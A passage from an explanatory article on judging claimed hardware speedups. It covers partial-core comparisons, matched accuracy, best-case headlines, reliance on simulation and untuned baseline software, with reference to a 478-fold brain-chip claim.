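| The comparison uses only part of the rival | One core of an H100 | Apparently not: the reports refer to an A100, not to one of its cores |
| The two sides differ in accuracy | Neural networks compared with very precise solvers | Unknown: the tolerances seem to match, but nobody has published the errors of the two sets of surfaces |

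Some of these signs matter more than others. A headline that gives only the top of the range is the easiest to correct, because the 2026 paper's abstract also gives the low end. Zuo and colleagues' abstract gave only the best case, so readers had to go through the whole paper to find the factor of 10 and the single core.

Relying on simulations is also a smaller problem here than in the two earlier cases. IBM's module did not exist, and the matrix solver's best case needed a circuit with 256 times as many cells as the largest one built. The brain-chip team had a working chip, so it probably had less to simulate.

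Untuned software is the most worrying sign, because it can change a result a hundredfold, as McGreivy and Hakim found, and readers can't detect it from an abstract or a news story. They can look for the name of the program that ran on the rival hardware, evidence that a specialist tuned it, and a comparison with the fastest published method for the same task. The public accounts of the 478-fold speedup include none of these details.
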